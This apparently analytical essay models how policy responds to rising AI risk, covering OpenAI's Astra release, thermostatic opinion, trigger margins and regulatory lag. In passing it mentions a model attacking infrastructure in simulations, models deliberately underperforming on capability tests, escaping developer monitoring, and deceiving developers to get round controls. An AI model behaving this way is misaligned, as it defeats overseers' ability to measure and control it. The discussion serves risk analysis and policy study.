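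OpenAI restarted the large run on August 28. Four days later, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it announced that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. The evidence for the threshold was strong. In expert-led tests, Astra found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and combined them to take control of the underlying computer. The evidence for the safeguards came mostly from OpenAI's own tests. In a set of attempts to get round its restrictions, Astra refused 91.5 percent of prohibited cyber requests, while its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59 percent. In simulations based on the Hugging Face incident, Sol without its usual safeguards tried to attack the surrounding infrastructure in 56 percent of runs, and Astra never did. OpenAI limited Astra's most advanced cyber functions to a small group of testers at first.

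Setting E to 0.915 on this evidence would be a mistake, because a refusal rate on a company's own test set measures one layer of protection against one kind of misuse, while E applies to the whole catastrophe hazard.

The halt clause did not produce a clean stop and restart. OpenAI specified the required safeguards during the 25 days between the first warning and the designation. By the time it formally declared the threshold crossed, it judged that the condition for lifting the halt had already been met. This is consistent with the framework's wording. But OpenAI had written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, and in August 2026 it was still describing that revision as future work.

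Part of the response was unrelated to the threshold. The two-week pause in training followed the Hugging Face incident, which did not involve Astra, and OpenAI cited both the incident and the warning about Astra as reasons for slowing down. A model in which developers respond only to a capability trigger would attribute too much of the August slowdown to the if-then commitment. It could include a second trigger for incidents and have developers respond to whichever comes first. OpenAI has since widened its checks. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, it described a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release. It also said it had held back a later model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to meet its safety standards.

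### Arguments for and against

People can agree on if-then commitments without agreeing on a forecast. Someone who expects dangerous cyber capabilities next year and someone who expects them in twenty years can support the same rule, because the second person expects it to require nothing for a long time. Agreement in advance also gives a company time to prepare. OpenAI credits its framework, first published in December 2023, with guiding it through the approach to the High threshold in biology in 2025 and through the Astra case. Anthropic counts the pressure its earlier policy put on the company among that policy's successes, and in version 3.0 it introduced public safety goals partly to create the same kind of pressure. Outsiders can also compare what a company does with what it promised.

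The comparison is difficult because the companies mostly assess themselves. At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the company's leadership decides, and a board committee provides oversight. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a 2025 critique, objects that the framework does not state how much assurance the safeguards must provide, and concludes that the framework is not much of a commitment. A review of *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* welcomes the new lower levels but finds that the company still relies on internal judgment with limited external accountability. Anthropic commissions an outside review about once a year, but the reviewer checks whether the company followed its procedures, not whether its decisions were sound. Version 3.0 of its policy also requires an outside review of a Risk Report if the report covers a highly capable model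 and the public version leaves out a lot.

The commitments also depend on tests that may understate what a model can do. Anthropic's review of the first year of its commitments found that some evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Anthropic judged the resulting risk to be small, but in general such errors delay the response, because a model can cross the threshold before its test scores reach it. OpenAI tries to allow for this by treating any single test result as a lower bound on a model's abilities.

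A more basic objection is that even a perfect commitment covers only one company. Google DeepMind writes that its measures would protect society only if all relevant organisations provided similar protection. OpenAI has proposed shared thresholds for the industry, partly so that developers who prioritise safety do not fall behind. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, OpenAI acknowledged that its pause in training and evaluation in September 2026 set it back against competitors.

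### Modelling a commitment

The evidence supports a step multiplied by a probability of compliance:

R(x) = c × S(x),

where S(x) is the step response and c is the chance that the company does what it promised. If c = 0.5, the risk in the worked example is 36.8 percent. (If the company either complies throughout or not at all, the correct method is to average the two risks, 20.2 and 50 percent, which gives 35.1 percent.)

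The probability of compliance, c, should depend on competitors. Suppose, arbitrarily, that a company complies with probability 0.9 when it has a clear lead or its competitors are also careful, and with probability 0.3 when a careless competitor is close behind. The second probability is above zero because a company may still delay voluntarily, as Anthropic did in November. If there is a 60 percent chance that a careless competitor is close behind, c is 0.54 and the risk is 35.6 percent. If that chance is 90 percent, c is 0.36 and the risk is 40.8 percent.

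The risk also depends on when a company breaks its promise. A company might keep its promise with probability 0.9 in the next-to-last doubling but only 0.3 in the last, when the reward is nearest. The average probability is 0.6, but the risk is 36.8 percent, compared with 33.8 percent if the probability were 0.6 in both doublings, because more of the hazard falls in the last one.

With several companies, each step applies only to that company's share of the hazard. If three companies contribute equally, the risk is 41.6 percent when one complies fully, 31.7 percent when two do, and 20.2 percent when all three do. This assumes that the companies that do not comply behave as they would have anyway. Anthropic disputes that assumption when it argues that a unilateral pause could make the world less safe. In the example, one company's full response removes 30 percent of the total hazard from the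 moment it begins, so its pause would have to make the other two 45 percent more dangerous to cancel the gain. Anthropic's argument is qualitative, so a modeller who accepts it has to choose a figure for this effect. A figure above 45 percent would make E negative for a company that pauses alone.

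## Linear and saturating responses, and thermostatic public opinion

If-then commitments and friction in government both produce sudden responses. Policy can also tighten gradually as people grow more worried, and the main theory of how this happens is the thermostatic model. In *The Public as Thermostat*, Wlezien (1995) compared the public to a household thermostat. When policy falls short of what people want, they ask for more. Their demand weakens as the government provides more, and it stops once policy reaches the level they prefer.

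### The two equations

Let L be the current level of policy, for example the defence budget, and L* the level the public prefers. The public's demand for more policy is the difference between them:

D = L* − L.

D is negative when people think the government is doing too much. Few people could name their preferred defence budget, so L* is not directly observable. Surveys ask instead whether the government spends too much, too little or about the right amount, which measures D. Researchers therefore estimate the first equation in this form:

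D(t) = a + b·L(t) + d·W(t) + error.

W stands in for whatever moves the preferred level, such as a foreign threat. If the public behaves like a thermostat, b is negative, because more policy leads to less demand for it. The second equation describes the government:

L(t) − L(t−1) = r + m·D(t−1) + q·G(t−1) + error.

G records which party is in power. Demand and party control are the previous year's values because governments make most budget decisions then. If policy follows opinion, m is positive. A positive m does not prove that politicians are responding to public opinion, because the public and the government may both be reacting to the same events. The distinction matters more for planning a public campaign than for estimating risk, which mainly requires knowing how policy changes as the danger grows.

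### What the spending studies found

Wlezien used an American survey question asked in the same words since 1973. He measured net support for more spending as the percentage of people answering "too little" minus the percentage answering "too much", and compared its yearly changes with the money Congress appropriated from 1977 to 1991. A 1 percent rise in defence appropriations, after inflation, lowered net support for more defence spending by 2.70 points. A 1 percent rise in combined appropriations for five social programmes lowered net support for each of them by only 0.18 points. Except for welfare, people did not reliably react to the budget of an individual social programme, which suggests that they noticed only the general direction of social spending.

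The defence results come closest to showing a response to danger. Wlezien measured the perceived threat by the public's dislike of the Soviet Union. When net dislike rose by ten points, net support for defence spending rose by 6.6 points that year and another 6.0 points the next. On his estimates, satisfying that extra demand would take a rise of about 4.7 percent in appropriations (12.6 divided by 2.70). This is a linear response in the public's preferences, although it rests on only 15 yearly observations.

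*Degrees of Democracy*, a 2004 working paper by Soroka and Wlezien, extended the analysis to Britain and Canada and used actual spending instead of appropriations. In the United States, a 10 billion dollar increase in defence spending, about 3.3 percent, lowered net support by 2.1 points. The perceived Soviet threat still had a positive effect, but the estimate was no longer reliable, partly because spending is a less direct measure of policy than appropriations. British opinion also moved in the opposite direction to spending on defence, health and education. Their later book of the same title examined 19 policy areas in the three countries and found evidence for both halves of the model, though its strength varied.

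The evidence that governments follow opinion is more mixed. In *Political Institutions and the Opinion–Policy Link*, Wlezien and Soroka (2012) combined surveys from 17 countries between 1985 and 2006 and scored support for government spending from −100 to 100. In their simplest model, a ten-point rise in support was associated with spending growth 0.74 percentage points higher the following year. After they allowed for economic growth and public debt, the figure fell to 0.43 and was only marginally reliable. Support in 1996 had almost no correlation with the change in spending over the next ten years. American opinion also drifted toward conservatism in the 1970s and toward liberalism in the 1980s. Wlezien points out that demand would have settled quickly if policymakers had responded only to public preferences.

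These findings are compatible with the jumps in the budget data. Wlezien and Soroka note that a household thermostat switches on or off, whereas the public's signal is continuous and shows how much change people want. Institutions with a lot of friction can still turn that continuous signal into a jump in policy. The thermostatic model therefore supports a gradual rise in demand for policy more strongly than a gradual rise in policy itself.

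### Where the model fails

The public can react to policy only if it pays attention. Wlezien found no reliable public reaction to spending on crime, foreign aid or space exploration, areas that mattered less to Americans than defence and social programmes. Soroka and Wlezien treat salience, the importance people attach to an issue, as a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies the effect of opinion on policy, so at zero salience the government does not respond to opinion.

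The public's response also depends on clear information about policy change, according to Soroka (2017). The Niskanen Center's *How Does the Public Move Right When Policy Moves Left?* (2022) reports Soroka and Wlezien's finding that television and newspapers give a good signal of the direction of national policy, and that the public as a whole, including people who follow politics less closely, adjusts to it.

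Finally, people need to know who is responsible for a policy, which is harder in federal systems because several governments act on the same issue. Wlezien and Soroka estimated that when government spending rose by one percentage point of GDP, support for spending fell by 2.3 points in countries with little federalism, 2.0 points in those with a medium level, and 0.2 points, statistically indistinguishable from zero, in highly federal ones. They think this overstates the effect of federalism, because their earlier work found a significant public response in the United States and Canada, which are both federal.

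The structure of government also affects the second equation. Wlezien and Soroka found that policy followed opinion most closely in countries with few parties in parliament and a relatively weak executive. The link disappeared where there were many parties, as in Italy and Israel. These estimates are imprecise because they come from 28 observations in 13 countries.

### Does the model apply to AI regulation?

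A poll in which most people want more AI regulation shows only that D is positive at one moment, so it does not test the thermostatic model. Respondents might prefer strict rules, believe there are no rules, or dislike technology companies. Demand could stay high for years without producing any law if m were close to zero.

A proper test would use surveys that repeat the same question before and after a change in policy. The United States has had two suitable changes, Biden's executive order on AI safety and Trump's revocation of it. The model predicts that demand for regulation would fall after the first and rise after the second, if people noticed them. But AI systems also became more capable between the two, which could have raised the preferred level L*. A rise in demand after the revocation would fit either explanation, so the surveys would also need to measure how dangerous people think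 AI is.

Clear responsibility seems to be the model's condition that AI policy meets least well. States, the federal government and developers all set some of the rules. Someone who hears that a company held back a dangerous model may conclude that regulation is working, even if no law required the delay. Defence policy avoids most of this confusion because the national government sets it. If AI safety became mainly a matter of national security, the public might find the policy easier to follow.

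People may still react without knowing the details, as Wlezien's results for social programmes suggest. They might notice whether the government is becoming stricter or looser about AI in general. The size of the reaction would be hard to estimate because AI rules, unlike budgets, don't provide one clear figure each year. The salience of AI can also change quickly, so a model based on calm years could underestimate the response after a serious incident.

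### The linear response

If a linear response reaches its cap when the hazard is K, then

R(x) = x/K for x below K, and R(x) = 1 above it.

The response's trigger is K/2, the point where it reaches half strength. A response with a trigger of 1/4 therefore reaches its cap at x = 1/2.

The thermostatic model leads to a linear response under two assumptions. The first is that the public's preferred level of policy rises in proportion to the hazard. The second is that the government closes the gap between actual and preferred policy at a steady rate m. Suppose the hazard grows at rate g and policy stays at a constant share s of the preferred level. Policy must then also grow at rate g, so g·s = m·(1 − s), which gives

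s = m/(m + g).

If the government would close half of a fixed gap in a year and the hazard doubles every year, m and g are equal and policy stays at half of the preferred level. If the hazard doubles every six months, policy stays at a third. (The figures here and in the rest of this section are illustrative.) In both cases policy is proportional to the hazard until it reaches a cap, but with faster AI progress, policy rises less for a given increase in the hazard.

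### The saturating response

A common formula for a saturating response is

R(x) = xⁿ/(xⁿ + cⁿ).

When x = c, the two terms in the denominator are equal and the response is at half strength, so c is the trigger. The exponent n sets how sharply the response rises around the trigger. With n = 1, each equal increase in the hazard adds less to the response than the one before. With n = 2, the response rises slowly at first, then faster, and then levels off. As n grows large, the curve approaches a step at c.

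One reason for responses to level off is the limited capacity of regulators. Suppose an inspector needs time f/x to find a problem when the hazard is x, because problems are easier to find when there are more of them, and time h to deal with each one. The number the inspector handles per month is

1/(f/x + h) = (1/h) · x/(x + f/h).

This is a saturating curve with n = 1 and c = f/h. As hazard rises, the inspector goes from spending most of the time searching to spending all of it dealing with problems, and the total cannot exceed 1/h.

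This argument needs care because R in the worked example is a share of the hazard, not an amount of work. A regulator whose output levels off while the hazard keeps doubling will remove a shrinking share of it. Suppose a regulator removes 90 percent of the hazard at x = 1/4 and can never remove more than that amount per month. By the end it removes only 22.5 percent, and the risk is 37.9 percent, compared with 20.2 percent if the share stays at 90 percent. Letting R level off in the formula therefore assumes that regulators' capacity keeps up with the hazard.

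Politics can also limit the policy response. In the thermostatic model, demand for more policy stops when people have as much as they want, which may be less than the danger requires. Wlezien found that when Americans wanted more defence spending, their support for social spending fell, and demand for AI regulation might fall in the same way during a war or a recession. If the linear response in the worked example stopped at 60 percent of full strength, the risk would be 31.3 percent.

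The last limit is how effective safeguards can be. Growiec and Prettner give several reasons why aligning a highly capable AI with human interests may be hard. One is that people may not get a second attempt if such a system takes control. Another is that training on human ratings of an AI's answers, a standard method today, is not expected to work for much more capable systems. In the worked example, this limit belongs in the maximum effect E. A modeller who also lowers the cap on R for the same reason counts it twice.

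This last limit may also change the kind of response people choose. In Growiec and Prettner's model, a planner acting for humanity may prefer not to develop the technology at all when extinction risk cannot be reduced to zero. Regulators who knew their safeguards had stopped improving might switch to a ban, and a saturating curve would then describe only the first stage of the response.

### Comparing the shapes

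The table compares four responses in the worked example. Three reach half strength at x = 1/4, and the fourth, the step, jumps from zero to full strength there. The starting risk is 50 percent, E is 0.9 and there is no lag. A lag would change the comparison. Effort is the strength of the response added up over time, and one unit equals a full response for one doubling of the hazard.

| Response | Strength at x = 1/8 | Strength at x = 1/2 | Strength at the end | Effort | Risk |
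|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2.00 | 20.2% |
| Linear, capped at x = 1/2 | 0.25 | 1 | 1 | 2.44 | 20.2% |
| Saturating, n = 2 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.94 | 2.04 | 24.1% |
| Saturating, n = 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 2.32 | 27.4% |

The linear response and the step give exactly the same risk. The linear response removes some hazard below the trigger, where the step does nothing, but it is weaker than the step between x = 1/4 and x = 1/2. On a plot of response against x, this gain and loss are triangles, each with an area of 1/16. They cancel because equal intervals of x carry equal cumulative hazard in this example.

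The saturating responses also gain something below the trigger, but they lose more above it because they never reach full strength. With n = 1, the loss is about three times the gain. That response is at only 80 percent of full strength by the end of the risky period, when the hazard is highest. Raising n to 4 lowers the risk to 21.5 percent, close to the risk under the step response.

The tie between the step and linear responses depends on how the hazard grows. In Gan's full-speed scenario, where more of the total hazard builds up at low x, the linear response would give a lower risk because it starts earlier. The two responses also give different risks if the trigger is so high that the linear response never reaches its cap. With a trigger at x = 3/4, the risk is 41.6 percent under the step response and 38.4 percent under the linear response.

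### What the comparison holds fixed

These results come from matching the responses at half strength, and other ways of matching them give different answers. A response could rise evenly with time over the last four doublings, as it might if a regulator added the same number of staff every month. It would start at x = 1/16, reach half strength at x = 1/4 and full strength at the end, and the risk would be 24.4 percent.

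| Step used for comparison | Risk with the step | Risk with the gradual response |
|---|---|---|
| At the start of the rise (x = 1/16) | 10.3% | 24.4% |
| At the midpoint (x = 1/4) | 20.2% | 24.4% |
| At the end (x = 1) | 50% | 24.4% |

In this example, the effect of gradual regulation on risk depends on what it is compared with. It adds 14 percentage points compared with acting fully at once, removes about 26 compared with acting too late to make any difference, and adds about four under another comparison. A step at about x = 0.34, roughly 1.6 doublings before the end, would give the same risk as the gradual response.

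The comparison at the midpoint also holds total effort fixed, since the gradual response averages half strength for four doublings and the step runs at full strength for two. The two responses therefore cost the same if the cost of regulation is proportional to its strength. The step gives a lower risk because it concentrates its effort in the last two doublings, when three quarters of the cumulative hazard accrues. This advantage assumes that regulators know how much time is left. If the risky period ended two doublings earlier than they expected, at x = 1/4, the step would have done nothing, while the gradual response would have reached half strength.

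The results for saturating curves depend on the match in a similar way. With n = 1, the response is at 80 percent of full strength when the risky period ends. If a modeller instead multiplies the curve by 1.25 so that it reaches full strength by then, the risk falls from 27.4 to 20.3 percent. The curve keeps its shape but reaches half strength at x = 1/6 instead of x = 1/4. Most of the apparent extra risk from a saturating response came from fixing the point of half strength.

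How to match a gradual response to a sudden one depends on what the modeller knows. If a developer has published an alert threshold, both versions should start at that level. Thermostatic studies estimate how much policy changes when public demand changes, which gives a slope but no trigger. The modeller then has to assume how quickly demand rises with the danger and where the response stops rising. For AI, both assumptions currently rest on judgment.

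## Triggers set close to the danger level

In the worked example, the shape of the response changed the risk by at most about seven percentage points when every response reached half strength at x = 1/4. Moving the trigger by one doubling of the hazard can change it by 18. The table shows the risk under a step response with E = 0.9, no lag and a 50 percent starting risk. (Its figures, like the others computed in this section, are illustrative.)

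| Margin in doublings | Trigger level x | Risk | Fall from the row above, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 50% | – |
| 1 | 1/2 | 31.7% | 18.3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | 20.2% | 11.5 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 13.7% | 6.5 |
| 4 | 1/16 | 10.3% | 3.4 |

With a margin of m doublings, the trigger sits at x = 2^(−m), and the cumulative hazard is

H = ln 2 × (0.1 + 0.9 × 2^(−m)).

The response leaves a tenth of the hazard in place, so the risk never falls below 6.7 percent however early the response starts. Each extra doubling of margin halves the part of H above that tenth, so the first doubling lowers the risk by slightly more than the second and third together. Two forecasters who disagree about whether governments will act three or four doublings before the end differ by only three percentage points, compared with 18 if they disagree about whether governments will act one doubling before the end or too late to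 matter.

### When the danger starts suddenly

The hazard in the worked example rises steadily, so a slightly late trigger does only slightly more harm. Danger might instead start abruptly at some capability level, for example when a system first becomes able to escape its developer's monitoring. Abilities do sometimes appear abruptly, and Kolt and colleagues cite OpenAI's model o3, which solved over 25 percent of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, when earlier models had solved 2 percent. Such a jump in a test score is a reason not to assume that danger rises smoothly, though it does not show that danger jumps too.

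Suppose the risk is 5 percent if safeguards are in place before capability reaches the dangerous level, and 50 percent if they come later. If everyone knew where that level was, the estimate would be one of these two numbers, and a tiny change in the trigger could switch it from one to the other. In practice, whoever sets the trigger has to guess the level. Suppose the error in that guess follows a normal distribution, and let d be the distance from the trigger up to the best guess of the dangerous level, in standard deviations of the error. The trigger comes first with probability Φ(d), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so

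risk = 5% × Φ(d) + 50% × (1 − Φ(d)).

The risk is 12 percent if the trigger is one standard deviation below the best guess of the danger level, 27.5 percent if it is at the best guess, and 43 percent if it is one standard deviation above. The estimate now changes smoothly as the trigger moves, although the danger still starts abruptly.

Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, makes a similar point with a toy model. The loss is zero until some property of the AI system, such as the resources used to train it, passes a critical value, and then the loss jumps. The property fluctuates randomly, so developers can lower the probability of crossing by keeping it well away from the critical value. The chance of an extreme loss is almost the same as the chance of crossing if the loss is greatest right at the critical value, but lower if the loss grows with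 distance beyond it. The model contains no data, and Perrier leaves open which property of a real system it would apply to.

Averaging over uncertainty about the danger level can make a small delay look harmless. If the trigger is set at the best guess of that level, postponing it by a tenth of a standard deviation raises the risk by 1.8 percentage points on average. That average combines a 96 percent chance that the delay makes no difference with a 4 percent chance that it raises the risk from 5 to 50 percent.

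Better measurement can lower or raise the estimated risk, depending on where the trigger is set. If researchers halve the error while their best guess and the trigger stay the same, the risk falls from 12 to 6 percent when the trigger was one standard deviation early. When it was one standard deviation late, the risk rises from 43 to 49 percent, because they are now more certain that the trigger is too late. In that case, the benefit of better measurement comes from moving the trigger earlier.

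### Averaging over an uncertain trigger

The same smoothing happens in the worked example. If a government will act all at once at some unknown hazard level, its trigger, then the expected strength of its response at hazard x is the probability that the trigger lies below x. If the trigger is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1/2, the expected response rises in a straight line and reaches full strength at x = 1/2, like the capped linear response. The saturating formula also gives the expected response if the trigger follows a log-logistic distribution (roughly a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) with its median at c.

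A smooth curve in a model can therefore describe either a government that tightens policy gradually or one that will act suddenly at an unknown time. The two give almost the same risk estimate, 20.2 percent for the gradual response and 19.8 percent for the average over possible sudden responses. But a sudden response could leave a risk anywhere from 6.7 to 31.7 percent, depending on where the trigger is.

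When the margin is uncertain, the correct method is to average the risks at each possible margin rather than use the risk at the average margin. If a forecaster gives even odds to margins of zero and four doublings, the average risk is 30.1 percent, whereas the risk at the average margin of two doublings is 20.2 percent. The average risk is higher because losing two doublings from a margin of two adds almost 30 percentage points of risk, while gaining two removes only about ten.

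Uncertainty about when a government will act can also lower the risk estimate. If the best guess is that it will act just as the risky period ends, using that guess alone gives a risk of 50 percent. If it is equally likely to act two doublings earlier or two doublings later, the estimate falls to 35.1 percent, because acting earlier reduces the risk and acting later doesn't increase it.

### What makes the trigger uncertain

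Part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of signal. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compare three signals that could trigger a response: the computing power used to train a model, the model's capabilities, and an estimate of the risk. Training compute is easy to measure and forecast, but they call it a very imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only to pick out models for closer checks. Risk estimates measure the right quantity in principle but are highly unreliable. They recommend using risk estimates to help set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those thresholds for decisions.

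The EU's AI Act uses training compute this way, presuming that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. According to Kolt and colleagues, the compute used to train AI models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2010 and 2024. At that pace, a compute threshold set ten times too high would be crossed about a year and a half late. If the hazard doubles every six months, it would double three times during that delay, enough to raise the risk in the worked example from 13.7 to 50 percent. Training compute also doesn't reflect gains from giving a model more computing power while it answers, which is how recent reasoning models acquired some of their abilities.

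Capability tests measure something closer to the danger, but they can understate what a model can do because the developer tests it incompletely or the model deliberately underperforms. Koessler and colleagues warn that risk thresholds could give companies an incentive to produce artificially low estimates. In the example with a sudden danger, if tests understate capability by one standard deviation, a trigger that seems safely early is actually at the best guess of the danger level, and the risk rises from 12 to 27.5 percent.

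Incident reports are a third possible signal, but the rules for them often require harm to have happened first. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) examined California's frontier AI law, SB 53, and the EU's AI Act. Under SB 53, copying a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) without permission counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer would see the theft but probably not the harm, which would happen outside its systems. The main trigger in SB 53 that needs no confirmed harm is a model deceiving its developer to get round controls. Under the AI Act, nearly every category of serious incident requires harm.

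Gomez and colleagues also designed eight criteria of their own and applied them to ten incidents, including state-sponsored hacking with an AI system and an alleged plot to make the poison ricin. The criteria worked well for single severe events with a clear link to AI, but were harder to apply to problems that build up across many users. For example, OpenAI has reported that about 500,000 people a week show signs of possible psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts while using ChatGPT, but there is no single incident to report. For such problems, Gomez and colleagues suggest a trigger based on an abnormal change in the rate of harm, as banks do with fraud losses. The evidence is limited because they tested only ten incidents, and other assessors might have classified them differently.

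An incident trigger that requires severe harm may leave no margin for preventing a catastrophe, because the first event to meet the definition could be the catastrophe itself. Counting near misses and stolen models as incidents would trigger a response earlier, but it would also trigger one for more events that would not have led to severe harm.

### Cooperation when the danger level is uncertain

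Uncertainty about the danger level can also weaken the response, because several governments or developers may need to act together. Economists have studied this in laboratory games designed with climate change in mind. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) put 400 students into groups of ten. Each player could buy up to 20 chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1, and every player received €0.05 for each chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each player lost €15. Before buying, the players proposed a group target and pledged an amount, but neither was binding.

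With the threshold fixed at 150, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When the size of the loss was uncertain, between €10 and €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the threshold was a random number between 100 and 200, drawn after the players had bought their chips, groups bought 77 chips on average, compared with 151 when they knew the threshold. Only one of these groups lowered its chance of the loss at all, to 93 percent. Players in these groups had proposed higher targets than the others but mostly bought fewer chips than they had pledged.

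The incentives explain much of the difference. When the threshold is known and everyone else buys 15 chips, a player who also buys 15 pays €6 and avoids a €15 loss. When the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each chip above 100 lowers the chance of the loss by one percentage point. The buyer pays €1 for that chip and gains €0.15 in reduced expected loss plus the €0.05 payment, ending up €0.80 worse off. The group as a whole gains a net €1.

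The same reasoning shows how uncertain the threshold can be before cooperation breaks down. If the possible thresholds span W chips, an extra chip is worth €15/W + €0.05 to its buyer, which covers the €1 cost only if W is below about 15.8. Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, tested this prediction with 500 students and five ranges, all centred on 150.

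| Possible thresholds | Range (W) | Outcome for the ten groups |
|---|---|---|
| 150 only | 0 | Eight avoided the loss |
| 145 to 155 | 10 | Four avoided it for certain, and six had at least a 30% chance |
| 140 to 160 | 20 | None avoided it |
| 135 to 165 | 30 | None avoided it |
| 100 to 200 | 100 | None avoided it, and one lowered the chance by 7 points |

Later experiments found weaker effects. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, had groups of six play ten rounds so that players could see what the others did. The probability of avoiding the loss was 90 percent when groups knew the threshold and 42 percent when it was uncertain. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range of possible thresholds. A warning precise to within 30 percent of the threshold did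 not help. With a warning precise to within 10 percent, the probability was 61 percent, but with only ten groups in each condition the difference was not statistically significant.

Hurlstone, White and Newell, in *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, ran a larger experiment with 750 people. When the threshold required half of the group's money, uncertainty did not reduce contributions. When it required three quarters, 64 percent of groups reached the threshold if it was known, and 28 percent reached the midpoint of the range if it was uncertain. Other groups learned from a warning halfway through that the threshold was higher than they had thought. They then contributed much more, but were not significantly more likely to reach the new threshold than groups that had faced an uncertain high threshold from the start, so a warning can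 change behaviour and still come too late.

These games had small stakes, so their success rates are weak evidence of the size of the effect in AI policy. In theory, the range of uncertainty that cooperation can survive grows in proportion to the loss, so governments that gave full weight to a loss as large as human extinction might cooperate under much wider uncertainty than the students did. But the players knew the range and that every value in it was equally likely, and nobody knows this about AI. *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game* found that cooperation fell most when players did not know the probabilities either.

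A modeller can include this effect by making the response less likely to follow the trigger. In the example with a sudden danger and a trigger one standard deviation early, the risk is 12 percent if the response always follows, 16 percent if it follows 90 percent of the time, and 35 percent if it follows 40 percent of the time. These probabilities are arbitrary, but they show that doubts about cooperation can matter more than errors in placing the trigger.

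A published capability threshold gives developers a known level to coordinate on even if the danger level is uncertain. But crossing the threshold does not in itself hurt anyone, so developers lack the fear that held the student groups together. For climate change, Barrett and Dannenberg propose that countries impose a penalty themselves, as the Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals did by restricting trade with countries outside the treaty.

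### Buffers and false alarms

Developers and regulators can allow for these errors by setting the trigger earlier, which lowers risk more when measurement is poor. Suppose a test is equally likely to show a quarter of the true hazard, the true hazard, or four times the true hazard. With the trigger at a measured x = 1/4, the margin is zero, two or four doublings, and the average risk is 26.8 percent. Moving the trigger one doubling earlier lowers the risk by 8.8 percentage points, to 18.0 percent. With a perfect test, the same move lowers it by 6.5 points, from 20.2 to 13.7 percent.

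People do not always add a buffer, even when it is cheap. In the 2025 experiment by Hurlstone and colleagues, groups that received the precise warning knew that the threshold lay between $108 and $132, so $22 per person would have made them safe. On average they aimed for about $120, or $20 each, and only two of the ten groups reached $132.

A buffer causes more false alarms. The table shows how often models at different true hazard levels would set off the alarm, assuming the test's error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of one doubling of the hazard.

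| True level of the model | No buffer | Buffer of one doubling | Buffer of two doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two doublings below the danger level | 2% | 16% | 50% |
| One doubling below | 16% | 50% | 84% |
| At the danger level | 50% | 84% | 98% |

With a buffer of one doubling, the chance of missing a model at the danger level falls from 50 to 16 percent. But false alarms accumulate over a series of tests. If a developer tests models at three, two and one doublings below the danger level, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 18 percent without the buffer and 59 percent with it.

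How large a buffer should be depends on how bad it is to act early. In the example with a sudden danger, moving the trigger earlier lowers the risk at a rate of about 18 points per standard deviation when the trigger is at the best guess, 11 points when it is one standard deviation early, and 2.4 points when it is two early. Someone who thinks a standard deviation of earlier restrictions is as bad as 11 points of risk should therefore choose a buffer of one standard deviation, and someone who thinks it is as bad as 2.4 points should choose two.

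Other industries accept very large buffers when the harm is severe. Koessler and colleagues report that British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant per year, and broadly acceptable below one in a million. In the worked example with a six-month doubling time, the hazard ends at about 0.96 a year. A trigger at one in 10,000 a year would go off about 13 doublings, or six and a half years, before the end. AI risk estimates are so unreliable that nobody could place such a trigger accurately, and most of the early restrictions might turn out to be unnecessary.

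A false alarm is also hard to recognise afterwards. If a developer adds safeguards and nothing goes wrong, the safeguards may have worked or the model may have been harmless. The developer can learn more by continuing to test the restricted model in a secure environment, and can relax the safeguards if the model turns out to be well short of the danger level. This makes false alarms less burdensome, and so justifies a larger buffer.

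## Regulatory lag measured against the speed of AI progress

An early trigger reduces the risk only if the response follows soon after it. Writers on technology law call the gap between fast technical change and slow legal change the pacing problem. Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011), in *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, describe the gap as widening because science and technology have sped up while legal and ethical oversight has slowed down. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation usually takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), most members of an expert panel on European AI policy expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it over the next decade.

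The pacing problem resembles an older idea, Collingridge's dilemma. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a new technology is easy to control early on, when nobody can foresee its harms. By the time the harms are clear, the economy depends on the technology and control is slow and expensive. Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the dilemma as a restatement of the pacing problem with the implied remedy of controlling technologies before they spread.

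The two ideas enter a risk model in different places. The pacing problem concerns the lag. Collingridge's dilemma implies that delay also lowers the maximum effect E. In the worked example, a lag of one hazard doubling that also cuts E from 0.9 to 0.6 leaves a risk of 38.4 percent, compared with 31.7 percent if E stays at 0.9. (These figures, like the others computed from the worked example below, are illustrative.)

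### Dating the stages

Regulatory lag has four stages. Recognition runs from the signal of a problem until lawmakers take it up, decision until a law passes, implementation until the law's duties apply, and enforcement until a regulator can punish violations. *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag* (Liu 2026), a paper about AI-driven robots and jobs, offers a useful rule that a lag ends only when the government changes an enforceable duty, opens a formal review or delivers actual support. Public statements and preliminary consultations do not count.

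The table applies the four stages to two parts of the EU's AI Act and to California's SB 53. The months are rounded.

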